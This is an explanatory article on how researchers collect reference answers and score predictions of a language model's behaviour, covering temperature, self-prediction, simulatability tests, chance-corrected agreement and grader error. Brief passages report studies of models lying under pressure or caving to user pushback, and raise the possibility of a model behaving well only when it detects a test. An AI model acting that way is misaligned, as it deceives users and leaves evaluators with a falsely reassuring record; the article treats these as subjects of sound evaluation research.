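# Using a model's own answers as ground truth when predicting its behaviour

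## What it means to predict a model's behaviour

A large language model is a program that continues text, so when given a question, it produces an answer. Predicting its behaviour means stating in advance which answer it will give to some input. Researchers check such predictions by putting the question to the model, recording its answer, and counting how often the two match. The method grew out of interpretability research, which studies how people can understand what a machine-learning system does. Researchers now also use it to test whether models can predict their own answers.

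People want these predictions mainly for cases that are impractical or too dangerous to test. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that a complex system is almost never completely testable, because no one can list every scenario in which it might fail. Other scenarios are easy to describe but too risky to run, such as testing whether an agent would misuse its access to a live payment system. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, hope that a model with some knowledge of itself could tell people how it would behave in unusual hypothetical situations. But evaluators can only score a prediction if they run the model, so they have to extrapolate from the cases they could test to the dangerous ones.

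### One patient at two ages

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns a public heart-disease dataset into yes/no questions. For example, an evaluator describes a man between 40 and 50 who has chest pain not typical of angina but a normal resting ECG, cholesterol level and blood pressure, and asks the model whether he has heart disease. Suppose the model answers "no", but answers "yes" when the evaluator changes only the man's age, to between 60 and 70. Predicting the model's behaviour here means saying what the second answer will be without having seen it.

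The model under study is the *reference model*. The *predictor* makes the forecast, and can be a person, another model, a simple statistic ("it usually answers no"), or the reference model itself. The recorded "yes" is the *reference answer*. If the evaluator asks several times, the reference answer can be a summary of the outputs, such as the most frequent one. The question about the older man is a *counterfactual question*, a variant of one the model has already answered.

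*Agreement* is the share of items on which the prediction matches the reference answer, with no correction for lucky guesses. A predictor that gets 72 out of 100 such patients right has an agreement of 72%. Mayne and colleagues had five models predict the answers of 18 reference models on seven datasets, showing the predictors only the original question, the original answer and the new question. Average agreement was between 64% and 75%, depending on the reference model. These figures for yes/no questions are hard to judge without knowing what a predictor would score by guessing with no information about the reference model.

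### What a recorded answer can settle

The model's "yes" about the older man is relevant to what the model does, whether the man is ill, and why the model answered as it did. These are separate questions, and the recorded answer carries different weight as evidence for each.

The record of a model's answer is by definition ground truth about what the model did, so no expert needs to confirm it or could overrule it. But the record covers only one occasion, with a particular model, wording and settings, so it doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer tomorrow.

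The record of the model's answer doesn't establish whether the man is ill. The dataset has a separate label for that, taken from a real patient, and the model's answer may well differ from it. A cardiologist who always predicts the correct diagnosis will therefore lose points whenever the model is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim define the task as reproducing the model's output "regardless of the true output". People find this unnatural. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, called the model a "robot" and explicitly told participants to guess the robot's answer without considering their own opinion. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, balanced their test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that knowing the true label was no help.

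The record is only indirect evidence of the model's reasons. The two descriptions differ only in age, and the model answered them differently, so age presumably caused the change for this pair, though a model that answers partly at random could have changed its answer anyway. We don't know how age affected the answer. It might have outweighed the normal test results, or it might have mattered only in combination with chest pain. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, regard the true reasons as inaccessible because the models are too complex for people to analyse by hand. Mayne and colleagues likewise hold that nobody can in practice observe a "ground truth" explanation, so they rely on behaviour instead. Their principle is that an explanation which reflects the model's real criteria should help an observer predict its answers to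 related questions. Even if the principle is right, applying it tests how useful an explanation is for prediction, and the reasons still have to be inferred from that.

### Tokens, temperature and written-out reasoning

"The model's answer" is less definite than it sounds. A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position.

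The *temperature* setting controls how random that pick is. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 for the older man. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.84, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 0.60. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always picking that token is called *greedy decoding*. An evaluator who works at temperature 0 therefore records "yes" and doesn't learn that "no" had a probability of 0.3. At temperature 1, the evaluator has to ask repeatedly to find that the split is roughly 70 to 30. Binder and colleagues took their main reference answers at temperature 0 and also tested predictions of the whole distribution at temperature 1.

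When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which is called *chain-of-thought*, the answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the question. At a temperature above 0, two runs may reason differently about the patient's symptoms and end at different diagnoses, even if the final word is nearly certain in each run once the reasoning is written. The predictor then has to guess an answer that depends on randomly sampled reasoning. It also matters whether the predictor may reason in writing. Binder and colleagues did not allow this in their self-prediction tests because they hypothesised that basic self-knowledge does not depend on it.

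### Who predicts, and from what

In *self-prediction*, the predictor and the reference model are the same model. Binder and colleagues wrote prompts that begin "Suppose you were asked the following", continue with the original question, and end with a question about a property of the answer, such as its second character or whether it is an even number. They asked about a property because a model asked simply for its output could ignore the hypothetical framing and just answer the original question. In the heart patient example, an evaluator might ask for the second letter of the answer, which is "e" if the model would answer "yes" and "o" if "no". The reference answer comes from a separate conversation that contains only the original question.

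Another design gives an observer the model's own explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a compact notation for it. The reference model $M$ answers a question $x$ with $y = M(x)$ and produces an explanation $e$. The evaluator picks a counterfactual question $x_{\mathrm{cf}}$, and the predictor $P$ guesses the answer twice:

$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{\mathrm{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{\mathrm{cf}}).$$

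The evaluator compares both guesses with $M(x_{\mathrm{cf}})$. If the model explained its "no" by saying the patient was relatively young, a predictor that has seen the explanation should be more likely to expect a "yes" for the man in his sixties. The increase in agreement from the first guess to the second measures how much the explanation helped. Mayne and colleagues express this increase as the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes, called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG).

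An outsider can also predict a model's behaviour from its past records alone. Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16 examples of a classifier's inputs and outputs, then predicted its output on new inputs without being able to look back at the examples. They averaged about 70% accuracy before seeing any explanation. The outsider can also be a model. In *cross-prediction*, Binder and colleagues trained one model on some of another's recorded answers and had it predict the rest. These results are mostly useful as a comparison for the other designs. If a model predicts itself no better than an outsider who has seen its record, its accuracy can be explained without any special knowledge of itself.

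### Where the explanation test comes from

These tests measure *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs, usually given an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tasks in 2017, when the systems in question were mostly classifiers. In *forward simulation*, a person gets an input and an explanation and has to state the output. In their version of *counterfactual simulation*, which runs in the opposite direction from today's, the person gets an input and an output and has to say what must change in the input to produce a different, desired output.

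Hase and Bansal gave the counterfactual task its present form in 2020. They edited the input themselves and asked people to predict what the model would do with it, because this scales better than asking people to invent edits. Their 32 trained undergraduates gave more than 2,100 responses on film reviews and census records, with the help of five kinds of algorithmic explanation, including lists of influential words, simple rules and similar past cases. Few of the explanations clearly helped. The participants' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it would help them, which is a good argument for measuring people's predictions instead of asking them how good an explanation is.

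Explanations in ordinary language created a new difficulty because they can give the answer away. If a model explains its "yes" with "this patient's heart is diseased", any reader can reproduce the "yes" without learning how the model decides. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) estimated that human-written explanations gave the answer away about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. To correct for this, the paper sorted items by whether an observer could recover the output from the explanation alone, computed the explanation's benefit within each group, and averaged the two results. It also used a language model in place of the human observer, which made large tests practical and has since become common practice.

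*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the counterfactual task to large language models that explain their own answers. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. Because the test question is new, an explanation that repeats the original answer reveals much less about the answer to be predicted. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca and explained that pork is uncommon in a Muslim-majority country. Asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted the second answer wrongly.

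Chen and colleagues found that, on yes/no questions, readers' inferences from the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched the models' actual answers about 80% of the time. It made little difference whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer, and explanations that people found more plausible were no better for prediction. The 80% is hard to interpret because it excludes questions for which the explanation implied no answer. Mayne and colleagues also object that accuracy was measured only with the explanation present, so it is unknown how well readers would have predicted the answers without it. For this reason, later studies, including Hong and Roth's, have the predictor guess once before seeing the explanation.

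### Three things called "self-consistency"

Papers in this area use "self-consistency" for three measurements that have little to do with one another.

It can mean *repeatability*, or how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. With the 70/30 split from above, two independent runs on the older patient match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). At temperature 0 they should nearly always match, regardless of the man's actual health.

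It can also mean *report-behaviour agreement*, the match between a model's reports of what it would do and what it does. Madsen and colleagues' "self-consistency check" tests this. In their illustration, Llama 2 judges a biology graduate unfit for a senior software job. The evaluator asks for an edit of at most five words that would make it answer "yes", and the model changes the degree to computer science. The evaluator then submits the edited résumé in a new session, because the earlier request could push the model towards "yes". The model answers "yes", so report and behaviour agree. Passing doesn't prove self-knowledge, because Madsen and colleagues concede that a model that imitates people well enough, both when judging résumés and when editing them, would also pass. For broader reports, the match can be very poor. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models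 how often they would do things such as cave to pushback or lie under pressure, and the correlation with the measured rates was +0.04.

Since *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), "self-consistency" has meant *majority voting*. A model answers the same question many times, reasoning step by step, and only the most frequent final answer is kept. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B, a large model at the time, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school maths problems. The technique is meant to get more answers right. It assumes, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, that different sound arguments lead to the same correct answer, while faulty ones lead to different wrong answers. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its runs (a self-consistent error),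 the majority answer is wrong and can't be used to diagnose the mistake. It is still a good reference answer for predicting the model's behaviour, because it is the answer the model gives most often.

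## How reference answers are collected

To collect a reference answer, an evaluator turns a model's raw output into an entry that a program can compare with a prediction. The evaluator has to decide which version of the model to use, which questions to ask, how often to ask them, and what to do with refusals and vague replies. Evaluators make these choices differently, so two careful records of the same model can contain different "true" answers to the same question.

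### Fixing the model and the date

A name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to several versions over time, so Binder and colleagues specified the version dated 13 May 2024. It is easier to keep using the same version of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and keep the file. Mayne and colleagues give download names for their Qwen and Gemma models. For the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which run only on company servers, they list the month of access (January 2026) and the service they used (OpenRouter, which relays requests to many companies' models).

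The company hosting a model could replace its parameters, add hidden instructions or run it at lower numerical precision without changing its name, and an evaluator can't inspect the model to check. Suppose an evaluator asks about a younger heart patient in January and an older one in March, and the model changed in February. If the answers differ, the cause may be the change in the model rather than the patient's age. The evaluator can avoid this by asking both questions in the same session and mixing all the items in random order, so that a change doesn't affect only one side of the comparison.

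Repeating some control questions helps to detect an unannounced change to the model. Say an evaluator asks 400 of them twice on the first day, and 92% of the answers match. If the evaluator asks them again a month later and only 81% match the first day's answers, the drop is too large to plausibly be chance, and the model has probably changed. The evaluator then has to collect the answers again or analyse the two periods separately. This check can still miss a change that affects only questions unlike the controls.

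A model's settings matter as much as its version. Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Mayne and colleagues had GPT-5.2 predict which customers of a bank had signed up for a savings product. It was right 78.4% of the time with no reasoning and 73.1% with the most reasoning. Its answers must therefore have differed for at least 5% of customers, although randomness may explain some of that. Blandfort and Pawar treat three large models with and without reasoning as six separate entries. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, also creates a new version, so its answers need to be collected again.

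### Choosing the questions

If nearly every model answers a question the same way, an evaluator learns little about the model under study from a correct prediction. Some researchers therefore keep only questions on which models disagree. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked whether models' judgements about grammar match the probabilities they give to sentences. They started with 1,048 pairs, each made up of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. For the main analysis they kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of their 21 models disagreed.

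Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, filtered moral dilemmas for Introspect-Bench, a set of tests of whether models can predict themselves. They combined six moral conflicts, such as honesty against avoiding harm, with five relationships, five settings and five complications. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one dilemma for each of the 750 combinations. Three models then acted as judges, and each stated five times how likely it was to choose either option. The filter compared the judges' averaged probabilities $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ using the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

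$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}(P_k \,\|\, M),$$

where $M$ is the mean of the three and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far each judge is from that mean. A dilemma had to score above 0.2. Judges who gave the first option 90%, 50% and 10% would score about 0.25 with natural logarithms, so the dilemma would stay in. At 70%, 50% and 30% the score would be about 0.05, and it would drop out. The filter kept 196 dilemmas.

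Models can disagree with one another while each gives the same answer every time, so disagreement between them doesn't mean that any one of them is unsure. Both filters also discarded about three quarters of their items, so a predictor's score on the remaining items may differ a lot from its score on everyday questions.

Mayne and colleagues needed pairs of similar questions, so they searched their datasets for cases that differed from the original case in at most two features. They made sure that each group of similar cases contained a mix of true labels. They preferred real cases because an earlier automatic method, which changed one feature at a time, produced impossible ones, such as a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about her is still a true record of its behaviour, but it may be weak evidence of how the model answers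 questions about patients who could exist.

Blandfort and Pawar wanted to predict how often a model does something in a given kind of situation, so they grouped questions into *conditions*. In their test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), each condition is one subject from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and the behaviour is giving up a correct answer when the user pushes back. Results for a condition depend on the particular questions in it. When Blandfort and Pawar measured the models again on new scenarios generated from the same descriptions, the new rates correlated at only +0.14 with the original ones. The generated scenarios may have been poor substitutes, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a record extends to every situation with the same description.

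### Asking in a new conversation

Each question needs its own conversation, so that the model's "no" about the younger patient can't push its other answers towards consistency with it.

A new conversation can still look like a test. Mayne and colleagues had three models score more than 145,000 explanations from 0 to 5 for signs that the reference model had noticed the situation was artificial. Only six explanations received a score above 3 from any of the three. In four, Gemini 3 Pro noticed that questions about diabetes resembled a well-known public dataset. In the other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 objected that a dilemma about a self-driving car was artificial.

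Six cases is very few, but this check covers only what the models wrote in their explanations. A model might recognise a dataset without mentioning it and answer partly from memory of the published labels. The record would then be accurate about the test but a poor guide to the model's answers about new patients. This matters more in tests of lying or misuse, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would leave a misleadingly good record. Evaluators can lower the risk by writing questions the way real users would and by reading the model's written reasoning when it is available.

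### How many answers to record

At temperature 0, one run per question is usually enough. Binder and colleagues ran each of 1,000 prompts 20 times at temperature 1 to estimate the model's whole distribution of answers. Twenty runs give a rough estimate, because each estimated probability must be a multiple of five percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues recorded a single output for each question. This limits the number of queries needed for 18 reference models, but it makes an unusual answer indistinguishable from a typical one. An unusual answer can also affect several results, because their method can use the same patient as the comparison case for more than one other patient.

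In the study, the model explains each answer either before or after giving it, with the order chosen at random. An explanation given first can influence the answer in the same way as written-out reasoning. Randomising the order keeps either arrangement from dominating the results. But if the order is drawn separately for each question, the model may answer first for the younger man and explain first for the older one. A different answer about the older man could then be due to the order rather than his age.

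The order of the options can matter too. If option A always comes first, a model that tends to pick the first option will appear to prefer A. For questions that compare two options, Blandfort and Pawar therefore present them in both orders. A model that always picks the first option then gets a rate of 50% for each, which correctly shows no preference.

### Turning text into an entry

A program can't compare a prediction with three paragraphs of medical advice, so evaluators restrict the answer's format. Mayne and colleagues end their prompts with a template that has a labelled field for the answer and allows only two options. For single-word answers, Naphade and colleagues ask for JSON, a structured format, and ignore capitalisation and punctuation when comparing the words.

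Recording only a model's forced choice can leave out its explanation. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths on both sides, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "Case 1" arbitrarily because the instructions required a choice. The recorded answer is "Case 1", the same as it would be for a firm preference. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to repeat the question several times to find out whether the choice was really arbitrary.

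Binder and colleagues reduce the answer further, to a property such as its second character, so different answers can produce the same entry. In their example, a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is "a" 70% of the time, since "cat" and "bat" share it. A prediction of "bat" will therefore usually be right about the property but wrong about the animal. Formatting can also spoil the entry. If a model bolds "yes" by typing two asterisks on each side, the second character is an asterisk.

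Evaluators who read probabilities directly from the model have a related problem, because a reply may begin with "Sure" or "Based on" instead of the answer. Song and colleagues added "My answer is" to their prompted questions and measured which answer the model was most likely to give next.

Some replies contain no usable answer. Binder and colleagues drop a question if the reference model refuses it or ignores the required format, because no prediction could then be correct. If the predictor refuses or ignores the format, they count its prediction as wrong, because it could otherwise raise its score by refusing difficult questions.

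This rule has a large effect when refusals are common. Before fine-tuning, the models in that study refused about half of the questions about their own hypothetical answers. A model that refuses half and gets 60% of the rest right scores only 30% agreement. If training makes it answer everything with the same accuracy, its agreement doubles to 60%, although its knowledge of itself hasn't improved.

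If the reference model's refusals are dropped, nobody tests whether a predictor can foresee them. Suppose the model refuses 20 of 100 questions about dangerous chemicals, and a predictor gets 64 of the other 80 right. The reported agreement is 80%, but it covers only the questions the model answered. If a safety team most wants to know whether the predictor can foresee refusals, it's better to record "refusal" as one of the possible answers.

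### Grading longer answers

Some behaviour, such as lying under pressure, has no fixed format, so someone has to read each reply and judge whether it occurred. When there are thousands of replies, evaluators usually give this job to another model. That model's judgements become the reference answers, even when they are wrong.

Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a rare behaviour. Let $p$ be the true rate of lying, $m$ the share of lies that the grader misses, and $f$ the share of honest replies that it wrongly marks as lies. The recorded rate is

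$$p_{\text{rec}} = p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

Suppose the model lies in 10% of its replies, and the grader misses 10% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the honest replies. The grader then records lies in 13.5% of replies, and a third of those are false alarms. A model that correctly predicted a rate of 10% for itself would seem to understate its lying by 3.5 percentage points.

How much grader errors matter depends on the score. Blandfort and Pawar mainly use the correlation between predicted and recorded rates across conditions. The formula can be rewritten as $p_{\text{rec}} = f + (1-m-f)p$, which is linear in $p$. If the grader's error rates are the same in every condition, a prediction therefore has the same correlation with the recorded rates as with the true ones, apart from sampling noise. Errors that vary between conditions do more damage. If a grader often mistakes role-play for lying,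 the recorded rate of lying will be too high wherever role-play is common, and a predictor that correctly expects honesty there will score lower.

Blandfort and Pawar use the same grader throughout wherever they need one. This stops a change of grader from looking like a change in the model's behaviour, but any errors the grader makes remain in the record. An evaluator can estimate the grader's error rates by grading a random sample of replies by hand, then solve the formula for the true rate. In the example, this is (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 10%. The sample must be large when the behaviour is rare, because at a 10% rate 200 replies would contain only about 20 lies from which to estimate how many the grader misses.

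### Freezing the record

The evaluator has to finish recording the reference answers before scoring any predictions. Someone who already knows the scores may recheck an ambiguous reply because it counted against a favourite method, or ask the model again after a surprising result. Each decision may seem reasonable, but together they push the reference answers towards the predictions.

Blandfort and Pawar split each of their evaluations into a development part and a test part, except one, which they used only for testing. They used the development part to choose the prompts and settings for each prediction method, stated their claims before looking at the test results, and then scored the test part once. They excluded cases in which a model's behaviour was nearly constant or too noisy to rank the conditions. The exclusion rule used only the recorded behaviour, so it couldn't favour one prediction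 method over another.

It helps to freeze the raw replies as well as the final entries. If someone later finds a fault in the grader, they can regrade all the old replies without calling the model again. The same version of the model might no longer exist by then.

### One patient, five records

Each of the five studies discussed here uses a different kind of record. The table shows what each record would contain for the older heart patient from the earlier example. The numbers in the last column are invented and assume a model that, when asked directly at temperature 1, answers "yes, he has heart disease" 70% of the time.

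| Study | What the evaluator records | What it estimates | Entry for the older patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of the temperature-0 answer, such as its second character | That property of the answer the model gives when it always picks the likeliest token | "e" |
| Mayne and colleagues | One output, with answer and explanation in random order | One draw from the model's possible answers | "no" |
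| Naphade and colleagues | The average of the probabilities that the model states after each of ten reasoned runs | The model's average stated probability after reasoning | 0.40 |
| Blandfort and Pawar | The share of repeated samples in which a behaviour occurs | The rate of that behaviour in one kind of situation | 0.62 |
| Song and colleagues | The difference in log probability between two sentences | How much likelier the model finds one sentence than the other | −1.1 |

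At temperature 0, the model answers "yes", and Binder and colleagues' method records the second letter, "e". At temperature 1, a single output has a 30% chance of being "no", and in this example it is. A predictor that expects "yes" is right by the first record and wrong by the second, although the model is the same.

Naphade and colleagues ask the model to reason about a dilemma and then state a probability for each option. Suppose the model does this ten times for the patient. In seven runs it puts the probability of heart disease at 0.55, and in the other three it gives more weight to the normal test results and puts it at 0.05. The average is 0.40, which makes "no" the likelier answer. But if the model had to choose the likelier option at the end of each run, it would choose "yes" seven times out of ten. The average of its stated probabilities therefore doesn't measure how often it would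 choose each option.

Blandfort and Pawar's method does not produce a reference answer for this particular man. The evaluator would group him under a condition such as "men over 60 with chest pain and normal test results", ask the model about many such patients several times each, and find that it says "yes" in 62% of its answers. A predictor could estimate this rate perfectly and still not know what the model will say about him.

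Song and colleagues' method doesn't ask a question at all. It compares the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences, which in their study differ in grammar. Applying it to a diagnosis is a stretch, but an evaluator could add either "This man has a diseased heart" or "This man has a healthy heart" to the patient's description. The entry is

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{diseased}) - \log P(\text{healthy}).$$

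A value of −1.1 means that the model gives the "healthy" sentence about three times the probability of the other. This difference may have little to do with the patient, since "healthy heart" is a more common phrase than "diseased heart". Song and colleagues limit this problem by using pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. They tested only open models, because the method requires direct access to the model's probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide.

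Such differences also occur in real data. Song and colleagues compared the sentence to which each model assigned a higher probability with the one it chose when asked. The chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models did well on the grammar task with both methods, so the mismatch doesn't simply come from misunderstanding the question.

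All five entries could be accurate records of the same model, and the right choice depends on what the prediction is for. If a clinic plans to ask the model once about each patient, the evaluator should sample answers with the clinic's prompt and settings, and repeat each question to see how often the answer changes. A developer who wants to know how often a model lies to customers needs a rate over many conversations. A single answer at temperature 0 could seriously mislead them, because a lie that appears in 10% of sampled replies may never appear at temperature 0.

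## Agreement reached without knowing the model

Predictions can closely match a model's frozen reference answers even when the predictor knows nothing about the model. A cardiologist who has never used a language model would expect heart disease in many older men with chest pain, and a capable model will often answer "yes" for the same men. Their answers agree because both reflect medical knowledge, even though the cardiologist doesn't know where this particular model goes wrong.

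### What solving the task is worth

Suppose every question in a test has two options, and the reference model picks the correct one 80% of the time. The predictor answers each question itself, without using any information about the model, and is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning the predictor is no more likely to be wrong on a question the model got wrong than on any other. Both are right on 72% of the questions (0.8 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 2% (0.2 × 0.1). With only two options, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 74% of the questions.

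This is close to the top of the 64% to 75% range that Mayne and colleagues' predictors averaged without explanations. Those predictors had also seen the model's answer to a similar question, so they may have reached their scores differently, but a predictor can score in the seventies without knowing anything about the model.

If $a$ is the reference model's accuracy and $b$ the predictor's, then agreement under independence is

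$$A = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

With $a = 0.8$, each extra percentage point of the predictor's own accuracy on the task adds 0.6 points of agreement, and a predictor that answers every question correctly reaches 80%. To get past 80%, it has to foresee some of the model's errors. The problem gets worse as models improve, because two independent answerers who are each right 97% of the time agree on 94% of the questions. Real agreement is often higher, since a badly worded question can mislead many answerers and related models tend to share errors.

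Now suppose the evaluator chooses the questions so that half of the reference answers are errors. The same predictor matches 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so agreement falls to 50%. With $a = 0.5$, the formula gives 50% for every value of $b$, so a perfect problem-solver scores the same as someone tossing a coin. The model and the predictor are the same in both tests, so the 24-point difference comes entirely from the choice of questions.

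### Constant answers and repeated answers

The easiest check to run is the *most-common-answer baseline*. The evaluator uses separate questions to find the answer the reference model gives most often, then predicts that answer every time. If the model says "no" about 85 out of 100 patients, this rule scores 85%. Some models are this lopsided. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model they tested, almost always picked the same option across a whole dataset. Because the rule uses only one fact about the model, a predictor that uses more detailed information about it should beat the rule.

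Counterfactual questions need a second simple baseline, which predicts that the model will repeat its original answer. This baseline is hard to beat when the change to the question is small. Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions. When the alteration only swapped a quantifier, such as "all" for "some", people were right 82% of the time before they saw any explanation. Their written comments suggest that many expected the same answer again on such easy items. When the alteration overturned an assumption in the original question, accuracy was 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

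### Chance-corrected agreement

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for comparing two human raters, corrects agreement for how often each side gives each answer. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of items on which the reference model and the predictor give answer $k$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k q_k.$$

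Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if two answerers each gave each answer as often as they do now, but independently of each other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

If a model says "no" for 90% of patients, a predictor that always says "no" has an agreement of 90%, but $p_e$ is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. Suppose another predictor also says "no" 90% of the time, but correctly identifies half of the patients for whom the model says "yes". It misses the other half and raises as many false alarms, so its agreement is also 90%. Its $p_e$ is 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), which gives a kappa of 0.44. Raw agreement therefore doesn't show whether a predictor can distinguish the patients for whom the model says "yes" from the rest.

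Another way to deal with lopsided answers is to change how predictions are scored, as Hase and Potts (2026) do in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They plant a cue in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and have a predictor read the model's reasoning to judge whether the cue changed the answer. One group of cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers only 16% of the time, so a predictor that always says "no influence" would be right 84% of the time. They therefore score predictions with the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers and the share of uninfluenced answers that the predictor correctly identifies. A predictor that always says "no influence" scores 0 because it identifies none of the influenced answers.

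Neither correction removes the agreement that comes from both sides being good at the task. In the opening example, the predictor ignored the model completely. Suppose "yes" and "no" are each correct half the time and both sides make their errors evenly. Then $p_e$ is 0.5, and an agreement of 74% gives a kappa of 0.48, which looks like moderate knowledge of the model. Kappa corrects for how often each side answers "yes", but not for their tendency to answer "yes" about the same patients because they both understand the question. If the correct answers are known, the evaluator can replace $p_e$ with the agreement expected from the two accuracies. That is 0.74 here, so the corrected score is 0.

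### Testing on the model's mistakes

An evaluator can also include more questions that the reference model got wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020) used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With this balance, if errors are independent, a predictor that relies only on skill at the task will agree with the model exactly 50% of the time. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested how well this works when the predictor is a language model. Their reference models were text classifiers for tasks such as sorting biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. The predictors were four language models with at most 15 billion parameters. Half of the test items were classifier errors, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

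Predictors given only a task description and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, scored above 70% on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half the items in each balanced test. To reach 70%, a predictor had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it matched every correct answer (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), so the predictors' errors were clearly not independent of the classifier's. Some of the texts may be ambiguous or mislabelled, in which case many readers would make the same "mistake". An evaluator therefore has to measure the baseline for a balanced test with a predictor that sees only the question, rather than assume it is 50%.

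Poché and colleagues then gave the predictors examples of the classifier's past decisions, with or without explanations, and asked about new texts. The explanations listed influential words, gave reasons in ordinary language, or named concepts that a method had found inside the classifier. Explanations brought small gains at best for three of the four predictors, and larger gains for Llama 3.1 8B, which matched the classifiers least well.

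The quality of an explanation also mattered little. In one test, the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method associated dentists with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Predictors scored 71.2% on average with either method, probably because they already knew what a dentist's biography looks like without the explanation.

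On film reviews from IMDB, the predictions almost always matched the dataset's correct labels, whatever the prompt contained. They agreed with the classifier only about 50% of the time, because the test was balanced between reviews it had labelled correctly and incorrectly. The predictors were therefore judging the reviews' sentiment themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. Asking a predictor to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most on an emotion dataset with labels as similar as "anger" and "annoyance", where the predictors couldn't easily work out the right answer on their own.

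Poché and colleagues conclude that the predictors mainly solve the task themselves and make only minor use of explanations. They concede that this isn't proven, because the explanations may have contained little useful information. The predictors were also fairly small, didn't reason in writing, and had almost certainly been trained on these well-known datasets. A larger model that can reason might make better use of an explanation, though it would also be better at solving the task without one.

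Hase and Potts use a stricter filter in another part of their study. They generate new questions and keep only those on which the reference model and the predictor disagree about the correct answer. With two options, a predictor that just gives its own answer should then mispredict the model's answer every time, so it has to use the model's written reasoning. But a different predictor disagrees with the model on different questions, so the two predictors' scores aren't comparable.

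An evaluator who selects for errors should also report agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers. In the opening example, these figures are 90% and 10%. Readers can weight them by their natural proportions to recover the overall figure of 74%. A single balanced score of 50% describes agreement on a mix of questions that users wouldn't send.

### Hiding the names of the classes

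If predictors take a shortcut because they recognise the classes, replacing the class names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on seems an obvious fix. The predictor then has to learn from examples and explanations which label goes with which kind of text, and without them it can only guess.

Poché and colleagues found a simple way to score well on this test. They wrote an "explanation" that only names the predicted class, so a decision for Class_0 comes with the concept "surgeon". This contains no information about how the classifier decides, and it is redundant when the class names are visible. When the names were hidden, it scored higher than every real concept-based method they tried. Once a predictor knows that Class_0 means surgeons, it can go back to sorting biographies on its own.

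This is a form of *label leakage* in which the explanation reveals what the labels mean, and the predictor uses this on new texts for which it has no explanation. The leakage-adjusted test of 2020 was designed for a different form, in which the explanation reveals the answer that the observer has to predict. Deleting the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because "operating theatre" points to surgeons almost as clearly. Poché and colleagues recommend including the trivial explanation as a baseline. If a method can't beat it, its score may come from decoding the labels.

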